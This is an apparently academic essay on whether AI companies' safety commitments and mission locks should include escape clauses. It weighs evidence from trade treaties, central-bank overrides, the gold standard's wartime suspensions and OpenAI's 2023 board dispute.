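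*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI followed this approach and guarded against the wrong people. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and a lot of computing power but rarely has enough cash for them, so it pays partly in shares. Employees who live on a salary usually want a stable employer, and suppliers who are owed money want to be repaid. Once they hold shares, both have more to gain from risky, profitable choices. They can also cripple the company by leaving, which most investors can't. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

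Its main example is the fight that followed when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered them all jobs. Some investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. Within days the board took Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Three months later, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but employees and Microsoft could leave, like the large country in the fishery, so investors did not need to outvote the directors or change the charter.

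The law may not help guardians resist this pressure. According to the chapter, the stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust would probably sue trustees who harm the company, but not those who allow unsafe and profitable strategies. A trustee who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has good reason to do nothing. Founders can also drift from their original mission. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit so that they would not have to pursue profit, then added for-profit companies when they needed more capital.

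Another promise that looked shallow, OpenAI's original cap on investors' profits, seems to have made it harder for the company to raise money long before any investor reached the cap. The cap was as high as 100 times the investment, and at that level Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion. Still, OpenAI later cited the inadequacy of capped profits as a reason to change its structure.

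The chapter calls its account of the Altman affair speculative. Employees who wanted to protect their shares had reason to support him, but so did employees who thought the board had behaved badly or that OpenAI's mission needed him. Their threat to resign doesn't show which motive mattered more. The chapter also cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, can stay loyal to a mission if the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers, so drift is not inevitable. Some scholars worry more about guardians who do too much. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the ice-cream maker's guardians harmed both its investors and its mission.

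If employees and suppliers cause the drift, they would have to bear some of the cost of escape. The chapter discusses a proposal for a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so employees and suppliers who pushed for profit would lose part of their own stake. The company could also pay them with the borrowed cash and give them fewer shares to begin with. Lenders who care enough about the mission to accept a low return would be hard to find, though. Tying employees' shares to safety targets would be simpler, but executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets that companies already set for them, and a three-year target misses dangers that appear later.

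To find out whether shareholding employees weaken mission guardians, researchers would need to compare companies that pay mainly in shares with similar ones that pay mainly in cash. They would look for cases where guardians blocked something profitable, and check whether the decision held and the guardians kept their seats. A company where guardians have never blocked anything is harder to judge, because its managers may have avoided proposals they expected the guardians to reject.

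## The case that a company cannot be compared with a treaty

Lessons from treaties may not apply to companies. Defenders of escape clauses and critics of easy exits disagree about what those lessons are, but both assume that they apply. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an escape clause works because of the two governments' particular situation, and an AI company's situation may be very different.

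The argument for escape clauses depends on five conditions. Those harmed when a party uses the clause must be able to retaliate. The pressure to use it must come from outside. An independent body must check that the escaping party has borne the penalty, and that party must then return to the rule. Finally, the harm must be something the parties can reverse or make up for. This last condition is only implicit in the model, where a year of high tariffs does a year's damage.

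### Who could punish a company

When a government raises a tariff, exporters abroad lose sales, and their own government can raise a tariff in return. If an AI company suspends its rule on safety testing for three months, the people who face more danger have no comparable way to retaliate. Some can cancel a subscription, but most aren't customers. The partner government in the model also has a reason to forgive an escape, since it may need one itself. The public will never need to suspend a company's testing rule, so it has no such reason to be patient.

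This objection is stronger against comparing companies with members of trade treaties than with treaty members in general. If a government suspends freedom of assembly during an emergency, other states lose very little, and the citizens who lose a lot are not parties to the treaty. We may therefore learn more about AI companies from evidence on human-rights emergencies than from evidence on tariffs.

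### Pressure that a company creates itself

Rosendorff and Milner assume that governments do not cause the shocks that hit them. They add that their main result would hold even if shocks hit both countries at once, so a race that puts every AI company under pressure at the same time does not by itself defeat the argument. It is a bigger problem if the party that wants to escape has caused the pressure.

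Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* treats political pressure as partly the work of lobbies that respond to the rules. If lobbies can profit from an escape clause, they have a reason to create the pressure that triggers it. Buzard finds that an ordinary escape clause then no longer provides useful flexibility, and suggests that this may be why the WTO ties emergency protection to measurable economic indicators.

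An AI company has even more control over the pressure it faces. Suppose it raises $10 billion on a forecast that its next model will be on sale by June, and in May the safety tests are running late. Its managers can truthfully say that a delay would endanger the company, but they set the deadline. Rival companies can also create the pressure they face. If one hurries because it expects the other to release early, and the other hurries in response, each can describe its rival's haste as an outside shock, even though both helped cause the race.

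Buzard's explanation of the WTO rules suggests a partial remedy. A company could tie its escape clause to an event that outsiders can observe and the company can't easily cause, and exclude its own finances as a reason for using the clause. Outsiders could observe a rival's release, but the company could sometimes easily cause one.

### Checking the payment and returning to the rule

Verification is easier to arrange. An auditor could confirm the payment from a bank transfer, but the company would have to appoint one it couldn't dismiss for an unwelcome finding.

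Checking whether an emergency was genuine would be harder for a company's mission lock than for a trade treaty. A trade investigator can study import figures and factory closures, but if a company claims that a competitor is about to release a powerful model, most of the evidence is held by the competitor.

Returning to the rule is also harder for a company than for a government. A government can lower its tariff again, and trade may recover. A company that skips its tests once has a product on the market, customers who depend on it and perhaps a successor already in training. It can test the next model properly, but rivals may have cut their own testing in response, which makes the rule harder to keep than before. Setting an end date for the suspension does not remove that competitive pressure.

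### Harm to people who never agreed

A trading partner that loses sales this year can earn the money back later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe or recall a dangerous model once strangers have copied it. The risk also accumulates each time a company suspends its mission lock. If each suspension carries an independent 2 percent chance of disaster, ten suspensions carry a chance of about 18 percent, even if the company pays the full penalty every time.

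The penalty in the model is meant to discourage routine escapes, not to cover harm to outsiders. Suppose an early release would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 2 percent chance of doing $500 billion of harm to other people, an expected harm of $10 billion. If the company would drop its promise rather than pay more than $3 billion, it will never accept a penalty that reflects the danger. An escape clause could therefore work perfectly for the company and still be a bad deal for everyone else.

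The people whom a suspension would endanger also haven't agreed to the escape clause. A government that signs a trade treaty accepts its partner's escape clause on behalf of its own exporters, even if it represents them imperfectly. When a company writes an escape clause into its safety policy, nobody accepts it on behalf of the people at risk. A legislature could do so by deciding which safety rules companies may suspend and when.

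This seems to me<br>

 a decisive objection to some escape clauses, though not to all of them. A company that publishes a report a month late can still publish it, and an auditor can carry out a postponed audit. Rules against irreversible harm could stay in force throughout, just as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids torture even in an emergency.

### Counterparties that a company does have

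Companies do answer to people who can punish them. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a commitment binds only if it is made before an audience that can and will punish a breach. Her subject is central banks, which politicians create by law and could abolish the same way. They hesitate because voters, unions and financial markets, none of which has signed a treaty with the government, would punish them for it.

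Audiences differ in how well they can tell a good excuse from a bad one. Voters can remove a government, but few will follow a technical explanation. Specialists will, though they have less power. From 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a money supply target every year and regularly missed it. It explained the misses to an expert audience, and according to Lohmann its reputation did not suffer. An expert audience serves much the same purpose as the penalty in the trade model, because it separates justified escapes from broken promises.

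An AI company's investors can withhold money, its employees can resign, its donors can stop giving, and a state attorney general can take the board of a controlling charity to court. But an audience with the power to punish the company will protect its mission only if it cares about that mission. Lohmann observes that financial markets follow the International Monetary Fund's programmes in poor countries for profit, not for the sake of the people who live there. Investors in an AI company may likewise punish it for keeping an expensive safety rule. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, the most powerful audiences, employees and Microsoft, used their power against the board.

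Donors may have better motives, but they lose much of their leverage once they have given the money. Attorneys general come closer to Lohmann's ideal, because they have a duty to protect charitable purposes and can excuse a reasonable departure. But they don't play this role for a company with no charity in its structure. Lohmann also warns that a country that copies another's central bank may not get the audiences that made it work. A company that copies a treaty clause runs the same risk.

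A pledge that depends on what rival laboratories do resembles a treaty much more closely. If two companies each promise to test their models for as long as the other does, either can retaliate against a lapse by releasing early, or forgive it because it might need forgiveness later. Rosendorff and Milner's argument applies almost directly to this case. But the two companies may be too forgiving, since much of the danger falls on other people.

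Companies also have an advantage over governments, because a company can sign a contract to pay an outside body whenever it suspends a rule, and that body can sue if the company doesn't pay.

### An official whom the government can overrule

Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking fits a company better than a model of trade agreements does, because one party binds itself instead of two binding each other. A government is tempted to create surprise inflation, which briefly raises employment. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, so the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. It can do better by handing policy to an official who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that official will do too little in a severe crisis. The government therefore keeps the power to override the official but accepts some penalty for using it, such as lost votes.

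*Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats 2007) sets out a simple version. If the government leaves the official's policy in place, its loss is half the square of the gap between inflation and the rate it wants. It overrides the official only if this loss exceeds C, the loss from overriding, so it tolerates any gap up to √(2C). An official who wants a rate outside that range chooses the nearest rate within it.

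Suppose the official always wants zero inflation, while the best rate for the country is zero in an ordinary year and 7 percent in a crisis. The government is tempted to go 3 points above the best rate, so it wants 3 percent in an ordinary year and 10 percent in a crisis.

| Cost of override | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% |
| 4.5 | 0% | 7% |
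| 18 | 0% | 4% |
| 50 or more | 0% | 0% |

The best cost of overriding the official is finite. At a cost of 4.5, the government tolerates a gap of 3 points, which exactly offsets its temptation. At a lower cost, some of the temptation still affects policy every year. At a higher cost, the official gives too little relief in a crisis, and at 50 or more gives none.

The government doesn't override the official in any of these cases, because the official anticipates an override and concedes just enough to prevent it. Geraats notes that an override could occur if the official were unsure what the government wanted.

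Mission guardians whom stockholders can remove have the same reason to give way early. An override may have influenced every important decision even if nobody has ever used it, so its lack of use does not show that the guardians are independent. Geraats mentions that when the Bank of Japan left its interest rate unchanged in January 2007, many people thought it had yielded to political pressure. Outsiders can rarely be sure, because an official who has yielded may act the same way as one who agrees with the government.

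In Lohmann's model, it is good for the official to yield to the government because the government, apart from its temptation, wants what is best for the country. Stockholders need not want what is best for the public. For them, a large shock may just be a very profitable opportunity, in which case guardians would concede the most when the most money was at stake. The model explains how an override affects guardians, but it doesn't show that the effect serves the mission.

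Geraats finds that an official who knows more about the economy than the government does has more freedom, because the government can't tell whether an unwelcome decision reflects stubbornness or a real shock. She thinks secrecy helped the US Federal Reserve resist interference from Congress while it brought down inflation in the early 1980s. Guardians who depend on managers for their information would not have this protection.

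Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that governments can design an override as precisely as Lohmann's result requires. In the example, somebody would have to know that the temptation was worth 3 points and set the cost at 4.5. Britain's finance ministry can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but an opportunistic government can exploit disagreement about which circumstances are extreme.

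One proposal is a monetary policy committee of two officials with overlapping terms, whose votes are public but whose preferences are not. A new member who secretly favours some inflation votes against it while shocks are small, to earn a reputation for toughness, but votes for it when a shock is so large that opposing inflation would do too much harm. The committee can then respond to emergencies without a government override. A company might get similar flexibility from guardians with staggered terms if they published their votes and cared about their reputations.

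An escape clause may work badly even when the penalty for using it is set correctly. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld 1991) studies governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes devaluation more tempting. The same clause can therefore work well or turn out far worse than a rigid rule, depending on what people expect. Something similar could happen to a mission lock. Investors who expect the company to remove the lock will pay a share price that makes sense only if it does, and keeping the lock would then disappoint them.

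### The gold standard's wartime exception

Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, describe a temporary escape that depended mainly on domestic commitment. Before 1914, many governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland argue that the public in the leading countries understood this promise to contain an exception. In a major war the government could suspend it, print money and borrow, but after the war and a period of adjustment it would restore the old price. Lenders who expected the old price to return would accept wartime debt on terms better for the government, which made the suspension more useful.

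Britain suspended payments in gold in February 1797, after a run on country banks and amid fears of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the war ended, because the Bank of England kept asking for more time. Bordo and Kydland regard the postponements after 1815 as departures from the rule, but Britain did return to gold at the old price, despite objections from farmers and manufacturers hurt by falling prices. Bordo and Kydland suggest that this record may have helped Britain borrow more heavily in the First World War. Britain suspended payments again in 1914 and returned at the old price in 1925, after a painful deflation.

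The United States suspended gold payments during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879, under an act that Congress passed by a majority of one. The narrow vote shows how hard it can be to tell a suspension from a permanent change while it is going on. To tell them apart, Bordo and Kydland look at official statements, parliamentary debates, how often a country suspends the rule, and what people do with their money. American investors accepted lower interest on bonds payable in paper money than on bonds payable in gold, which suggests that they expected the paper to regain its value. When a company suspends a safety rule, there is no similar bond to show whether investors expect the rule to return.

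Not every country returned to gold at the old value. France went back in 1928 at a fraction of it, and Italy spent more than half of the period off gold. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* counts 38 suspensions, of which 24 ended in a return without devaluation. That is a respectable record for a promise that no court enforced, but the other 14, more than a third, did not end as promised.

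The gold standard shows that a temporary escape can work without a treaty partner who retaliates, but governments had a particular reason to return to gold. They would need to borrow for the next war, and their potential lenders included people who would have lost money from a broken promise. At an AI company, the people who provide funding are usually not the people a broken promise would harm, because investors supply the money and the public bears much of the danger. A company that never restores a safety rule may therefore find it no harder to raise funds.

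A company could more easily copy two details of the period. An 1844 law limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government let the Bank exceed that limit, but the Bank kept exchanging notes for gold and soon withdrew the extra notes. A company could relax a secondary safeguard in an emergency while keeping its central promise. Sweden's parliament could change the country's gold laws only by making the same decision twice, with an election in between. A charter could require two identical votes a year apart, which would give temporary pressure time to pass.

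### The conditions compared

A company can write some of the conditions into its own documents, but others depend on people and events outside its control.

| Condition | Do treaties meet it? | Could a charter or safety policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Those who suffer from an escape can retaliate | Usually in trade, rarely in human rights | Partly: rivals can if the pledge depends on their conduct, but the public mostly can't |
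| The pressure comes from outside | Often, though lobbies and governments create some of it | Only if the trigger is an event that the company can't easily bring about |
| An outside body verifies payment | To some extent in trade; human-rights treaties normally require no payment | Yes, with an auditor whom the company can't dismiss |
| The party returns to the rule | Treaties require it, but states may delay | A policy can set an end date, but lasting competition may defeat it |
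| The parties can reverse or compensate the harm | Largely in trade, often not in human rights | Yes for late reports and audits, no for a catastrophic release |
| Those at risk have consented | Only through their governments | No, unless a legislature or another public body decides for them |

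## Do flexible treaties attract more members and deeper promises?

An escape clause might lead more states to join a treaty, lead them to make deeper promises, or change what they do after joining. Scholars who write that flexibility promotes cooperation may mean any of these effects, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Most of the statistical work is on trade, where researchers can look up tariffs and count shipments.

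### How common the clauses are

Only 19 percent of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have an escape clause, but such clauses are much more common in preferential trade agreements, in which two or more countries open their markets to one another. In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (2015), Baccini, Dür and Elsig checked 587 of these agreements, signed between 1945 and 2009, for four provisions. One lets a country suspend tariff cuts when it has trouble paying for its imports, and another lets it protect an industry that imports are harming. The other two let it put extra duties on goods that a foreign government has subsidised or that a foreign firm sells abnormally cheaply. All four appear in 260 agreements, and none appear in 73.

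Nearly nine in ten trade agreements had at least one escape clause, far above the 5.4 percent that Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal reported for all economic agreements. Part of the gap is probably due to what the researchers counted, since some lawyers would call a duty on subsidised goods a remedy for unfair competition rather than an escape.

Negotiators also limit the use of escape clauses. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, coded 330 trade agreements made since 1960. About three quarters restrict these clauses in some way, though only about a fifth restrict emergency protection as heavily as the WTO does.

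Governments clearly want escape clauses in trade agreements, but that isn't evidence of what the clauses achieve. The clauses' popularity also makes their effects harder to measure, because it leaves few agreements without one for comparison.

### Countries that can use antidumping law

Kucik and Reinhardt's *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008) got around this problem by comparing countries that could use a treaty's escape clause with countries that mostly couldn't, instead of comparing treaties. The escape was the antidumping duty, an extra tax on imports that foreign firms sell below the normal price. WTO rules let every member impose one, but in practice a member needs its own antidumping law and officials who can investigate complaints. Eight countries had the necessary rules in 1980 and nearly 100 had them by 2008, according to Kucik.

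Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with an antidumping law were more likely to join the WTO. These countries also accepted tighter ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Kucik's dissertation estimates that having such a law lowered the average member's actual tariffs by 30 percent.

A simple comparison of the two groups could produce the same figure even if the law did nothing. Suppose 65 countries have open economies and charge tariffs of 4 percent, while 35 are protectionist and charge 12 percent. If 40 of the open countries and 10 of the protectionist ones pass an antidumping law, and none of them changes its tariffs as a result, the average tariff is 5.6 percent in countries with the law and 8 percent in the rest. The average is 30 percent lower in countries with the law only because open countries were more likely to pass it.

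This danger is real, because Kucik and Reinhardt also found that countries joining the WTO were more likely to adopt antidumping laws. The law could be a result of membership as well as a cause. They therefore modelled a country's choice to have the law together with the decisions the law is supposed to affect. This kind of correction usually relies on something that makes a country more likely to pass the law but doesn't otherwise affect its tariffs. In the imaginary case, if a travelling legal adviser persuaded some countries at random to pass the law, their tariffs would be no lower on average than other countries', and the apparent effect would disappear. Kucik and Reinhardt still found their effects after the correction.

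That is a good but incomplete answer to the suspicion that free-trading countries simply select themselves. Such a correction relies on a factor that must influence tariffs only through the law, and nobody can prove that it does. The most likely problem is the ability of a country's civil service. Kucik notes that developing countries are less likely to have the lawyers and officials that an antidumping system requires. A country that has them can also handle long negotiations over WTO membership and collect taxes at home instead of at the border. If the correction missed some of this, Kucik and Reinhardt overestimated the effect of antidumping law.

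Their results are also relevant to the critics' fear that easy exits attract insincere members. If the antidumping rules had mainly attracted governments that meant to keep imports out, countries with these laws should charge higher tariffs than others, but they charge lower ones. These countries might still be using antidumping duties to keep imports out, though that matters more for how members behave than for which countries join.

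### More members

Kucik and Reinhardt's finding on membership covers only the WTO. Countries outside it have no right to the low tariffs that members grant one another, so they already have a strong reason to join, and an escape clause may need to add only a small incentive. The same clause might do little to attract members to a treaty that offers them less.

Baccini and colleagues found that the number of member countries in a preferential trade agreement made practically no difference to its number of escape clauses, after controlling for depth, wealth, trade and form of government. This is a weak test of whether escape clauses attract members, because 358 of the 587 agreements they studied were bilateral, and the parties to a bilateral agreement are normally chosen before drafting starts.

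*When Win-Sets Turn Volatile*, a conference paper by Biffi and Winkler, poses a more serious challenge. Rosendorff and Milner's argument implies that escape clauses should help governments facing political or economic turmoil at home to sign trade agreements. Biffi and Winkler found that such governments were less likely to sign them, even though escape clauses are widely available. They connect this to a slowdown in treaty-making, from about 28 new preferential trade agreements a year between 1990 and 2004 to about 16 a year between 2005 and 2020. They acknowledge that other scholars think countries had already made most of the agreements worth making.

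When governments signed agreements in uncertain times, they tended to include more provisions for revisiting the terms, such as committees that meet after ratification. These provisions are closer to an amendment route than to an escape clause, which suggests that nervous governments want to be able to change a rule as well as temporarily escape it. Biffi and Winkler's result limits the case for escape clauses but doesn't refute it, because the same governments might have signed even fewer agreements if every agreement had been rigid.

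Treaties can also combine wide membership with demanding terms without relying on flexibility. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* cites earlier work on one of Koremenos's samples in which agreements with more demanding terms on paper tended to have more members. It also cites an argument by the political scientist Michael Gilligan that wide membership need not weaken a treaty if each member can accept a different level of obligation. For example, a poor country might promise to cut its tariffs to 20 percent and a rich one to 5 percent, so neither would need to escape from a standard designed for the other.

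The evidence that an available escape attracts members is therefore respectable for the WTO and thin elsewhere.

### Deeper terms

Researchers have more consistently found a link between flexibility and depth. Kucik and Reinhardt found it in the ceilings that countries accept on their tariffs. Baccini and colleagues list a 2014 work by Johns among those that had argued for or shown such a link, and they extended this research by looking for it across hundreds of separate agreements.

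The index of depth had 48 items, on subjects such as services, foreign investment, patents and government purchasing. The deepest agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to contain all four escape clauses, with an uncertainty range of 52 to 71. They also gave members about eight more years to phase in their tariff cuts.

The pattern was much stronger among non-democracies, as the average number of escape clauses, out of a possible four, shows.

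| | Shallow agreements | Deep agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 2.88 | 3.57 |
| Non-democracies | 1.95 | 3.64 |

Baccini and colleagues expected this difference. Voters can easily see a tariff and may punish the politicians who raise it, but few follow antidumping cases. A democratic government that wants to help an industry quietly therefore wants escape clauses even in an agreement that demands little. An autocrat can just raise the tariff, and needs the clauses only when a deep agreement forbids this. If this is right, some escape clauses exist to hide protection from the public rather than to provide the emergency insurance that Rosendorff and Milner describe.

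Baccini and colleagues did not test whether flexibility leads to depth or the reverse. Governments may promise more because they know they can escape. Or they may decide on a deep agreement first, then add escape clauses when threatened industries start to lobby. Baccini and colleagues lean towards the second account for preferential trade agreements, because governments usually announce how ambitious an agreement will be long before they discuss its escape clauses. But the two accounts are hard to separate, since a minister may announce an ambitious agreement only because she expects to get escape clauses later.

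Kucik's dissertation supports the idea that lobbying shapes these clauses. Firms that compete with imports want their government to be able to escape. Exporters want escape restricted, because a foreign government that escapes shuts them out of its market. Kucik scored agreements from 0 to 25, with higher scores for tighter limits on escape, and measured a country's bargaining power by its share of the members' combined economy. As bargaining power rose from zero to its maximum, the predicted score fell from about 12 to under 5 for a country dominated by import-competing firms, and rose from about 5 to nearly 10 for one dominated by exporters. Protectionist countries also sign fewer agreements, which could distort the comparison. Kucik allowed for this by first estimating which pairs of countries would sign, partly from the distance between their capitals, and the pattern held.

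His best illustration is a pair of agreements that Turkey made in 1998, one with Slovakia and one with Hungary. In each, both sides promised to abolish tariffs on industrial goods within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all five of the common escape clauses, while the Hungarian one set rules for only two. Hungary had a bigger economy than Slovakia and faced more competition from Turkish imports, so it had more reason to ask for looser rules and more bargaining power to get them. Two agreements are only an illustration, but Slovakia was willing to promise the same free trade in industrial goods as Hungary without Hungary's looser terms.

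Even if Kucik's theory is right, escape clauses may make deep agreements possible, because an industry that wins a clause may drop its opposition to a treaty it would otherwise have blocked. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to study negotiations in which an industry asked for an escape clause and didn't get one.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure flexibility. If an agreement never mentions antidumping duties, Kucik counts it as flexible because nothing in it limits how members use them. Baccini and colleagues count it as rigid because they think a member that imposed such a duty would be breaking its promise. Either reading is defensible, and the answer may depend on other law that binds the parties. Turkey and Hungary, for example, still had to follow WTO rules on matters that their own agreement left open.

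Baccini and colleagues found that agreements with more escape clauses also contain more "strings", their term for limits on how members use the clauses. One string, for example, lets members protect a struggling industry only while they phase in their tariff cuts. Deep agreements had more strings even after controlling for the number of escape clauses. Many of the deep agreements that Baccini and colleagues call flexible would therefore probably count as rigid by Kucik's measure. Both datasets are compatible with the more modest claim that governments regulate escape in more detail when they promise more.

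Length may explain some of this, because a long treaty has room for more commitments, more exceptions and more limits on the exceptions. Baccini and colleagues took account of this when they studied the limits, by holding depth constant, but they had no separate measure of length or detail when they compared depth with escape clauses.

Copying is another reason for caution. Kucik says that the agreements among Central and Eastern European countries are strikingly alike, and Baccini, Dür and Westerwinter argue more generally that trade rules spread from one agreement to the next. If a dozen governments reuse the same draft, their agreements are closer to one decision than to twelve. The 587 agreements may therefore provide much less independent evidence than 587 separate decisions would.

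### Changed conduct

Even a perfect correlation between escape clauses and ambitious promises would not show whether governments behaved differently. Kucik and Reinhardt's result on applied tariffs is important because it concerns what governments did. But importers pay antidumping duties just as they pay tariffs, so a government could lower its tariffs and make up for it with antidumping duties.

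A few antidumping duties could offset a broad tariff cut. Suppose a country cuts its tariff from 10 percent to 7 on each of a hundred products, then adds a 60 percent antidumping duty on top of the tariff for five of them. The simple average of its import taxes on the hundred products is back at 10 percent.

Kucik thinks that governments rarely replace tariffs with escape clauses. He argues that if they did, they would use the clauses much more often. In about ten years, the parties to Turkey's agreements with Hungary and Slovakia used an escape clause once, against Hungarian plastic piping. But he also cites research in which the threat of a duty was enough to change how exporters behaved, and in which trade fell while officials were still investigating. If so, a clause can keep out imports without anyone formally using it, and a low count of duties is weak evidence that the clause has little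 effect.

He also compares the gains with the losses, citing one estimate that joining the GATT or the WTO raises a country's trade by 40 percent and another that antidumping costs the United States only 2 percent. The comparison is unconvincing because a member might have gained most of the 40 percent without any antidumping law, so the figure doesn't measure what flexibility contributed. The 40 percent estimate is also in doubt. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* reports that later models, with better controls for each country's other trade barriers, found a fairly small effect of membership.

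Direct tests of whether governments replace tariffs with antidumping measures have had mixed results. Silberberger and Stender's *False Friends?* found that countries in a regional trade agreement were generally less likely to use antidumping measures against one another, and that better tariff treatment of a partner generally went with fewer such measures. But other researchers found that larger tariff cuts agreed at the WTO's creation made later antidumping investigations slightly more likely. Both findings could be true, since a government might spare its regional partners while using antidumping duties against the rest of the world. Moore and Zanardi, whom Kucik cites on the critics' side, found little evidence that antidumping consistently promotes trade.

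In *Does Institutional Design Matter?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016) studied the volume of trade rather than tariffs. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether partners in each kind of agreement traded more than predicted. Agreements with unrestricted escape clauses increased trade less than agreements with no escape clause. Agreements that placed some restrictions on using the clause increased trade more than either, but beyond a certain point, further restrictions made agreements less effective.

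This is close to what Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts, with the best results where escape is neither unrestricted nor prohibitively difficult. Bearce and colleagues also concluded that most agreements would promote more trade if they restricted escape more, which fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that political leaders prefer to keep escape easy. The result from Bearce and colleagues could still reflect selection, since countries that expect to trade heavily may take more care over their escape clauses. Governments also want things other than trade from an agreement, so a clause that is too loose for trade might still suit the governments that wrote it.

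Kucik also found a sign that the terms of escape clauses affect how countries behave. He compared the average number of antidumping measures countries used in the five years before and after joining an agreement. Members of the loosest agreements used about half a measure more after joining, while members of the strictest used more than one and a half fewer. The comparison is rough because he counted measures against all countries, not just fellow members, and looked at only one escape clause.

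Attracting more members can also make a treaty less effective. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimates the trade effects of the GATT and the WTO separately. Each increased trade most when it had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as more joined until it was no longer statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that decisions require consensus, so each new member can block new rules or obstruct the enforcement of old ones. Other explanations are possible, because much else changed over the decades in which membership grew, and the first rounds of negotiation had easy tariff cuts to make. But if the consensus explanation is right, an escape clause that attracts more members could also make a treaty less effective.

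Outside trade, the evidence on conduct is less encouraging. In work that Kucik summarises, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found little evidence that the design of an alliance treaty affects whether allies honour it. Changes in the balance of power mattered much more. Kucik considers alliances the hardest case for the theory, because keeping the promise can mean going to war.

### What a company would need

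The WTO evidence gives some reason to expect that more companies would adopt mission locks if they could suspend them, provided that a company gets something valuable for adopting one, as countries do when they join. But each company adopts its lock alone, so evidence about the number of members is little help in predicting whether a company's own promise will hold.

Deeper terms would help a company's mission only if the company acted on them. A company could easily add ten commitments and ten exceptions to its safety policy and still release the same models on the same dates. Yet the new policy would score as deeper and more flexible on an index that counts provisions.

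A mission lock has to change what a company does, making it delay a model, pay for a safeguard or turn down a contract when it would otherwise have done the profitable thing. Among the trade results, Kucik and Reinhardt's finding on applied tariffs comes closest to showing this sort of change. An equivalent study of AI companies would compare release decisions at those with and without a usable escape clause. This would be much harder, because governments publish their tariffs product by product, but a company rarely reveals when it would have released a model if it had made no promise. There are also too few leading AI companies for the statistical methods that trade researchers use.

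If the finding by Bearce and colleagues applies to companies at all, a safety rule with no escape clause may achieve more than the same rule would if managers could suspend it whenever they liked, but less than it would if they could suspend it only under real restrictions.

Even this may be too hopeful for the most serious promises. Tariff agreements affect thousands of small decisions every year, and a government can comply in most of them with little sacrifice. A promise to withhold a dangerous model is more like an alliance, because the company may have to keep it only once, when doing so means giving up an enormous amount. For alliances, Leeds found that the wording of the treaty made little difference.

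## What keeps states from overusing escape clauses?

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments use an escape clause sparingly because they must give something up each time they use it. The early GATT seemed to work that way, since exporters hurt by an emergency tariff could claim compensation. But Pelc's study of how governments use trade escape clauses, *Seeking Escape* (2009), found that compensation was widespread only in the 1950s. Governments still rarely invoked the clause after that, so something other than compensation must have restrained them.

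### Showing need instead of paying

In Pelc's alternative, payment alone doesn't release a government from a tariff promise. The government has to show the other members that it needs relief, for example with evidence that a surge of imports has injured an industry.

Requiring payment shows how much a government wants relief, while requiring proof shows whether it has a good reason, so the two rules can lead to protection for different industries. Suppose a government would gain 8 units of political support by protecting a profitable industry with a strong lobby, and 3 by protecting a failing industry with a weak one. If using the escape clause requires a payment equivalent to 5 units, the government protects only the profitable industry. If it requires proof of injury instead, only the failing industry can qualify.

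Rosendorff and Milner could reply that proving injury is also a burden, and they do count it among the burdens of using an escape clause. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, but it matters to anyone drafting a clause who must decide whether to require payment or evidence.

Pelc (2016) argues in *The Great Recession and Beyond*, the last chapter of a book on trade exceptions, that governments have favoured exceptions with conditions attached, and that loose exceptions failed through disuse rather than abuse. His oldest example is *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty, but governments hardly ever invoke it openly. "Governments seek paperwork," he concludes. This makes sense if a government wants its partners to go on trusting it, because only a demanding exception lets it prove that it had a special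 reason.

How often governments use each exception is only rough evidence that paperwork deters them, because the exceptions serve different purposes. In *The Evolving Design of Flexibility*, Pelc reports that governments use the temporary escapes in trade law far more than the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT. But Article XX covers permanent measures, such as a ban on toys with lead paint, and a government cites it only after another member has challenged the measure. Governments would therefore cite it less often even if paperwork didn't deter them.

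### A cheaper route beside a dearer one

When two legal routes give nearly the same protection, governments do consider what each requires of them. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, compared emergency protection under Article XIX, which trade lawyers call a safeguard, with antidumping duties. Between 1987 and 1994, governments imposed 18 safeguards and more than 700 definitive antidumping measures, including 132 in 1993 alone. Counting only safeguards would therefore greatly understate how often governments sought relief from their trade commitments.

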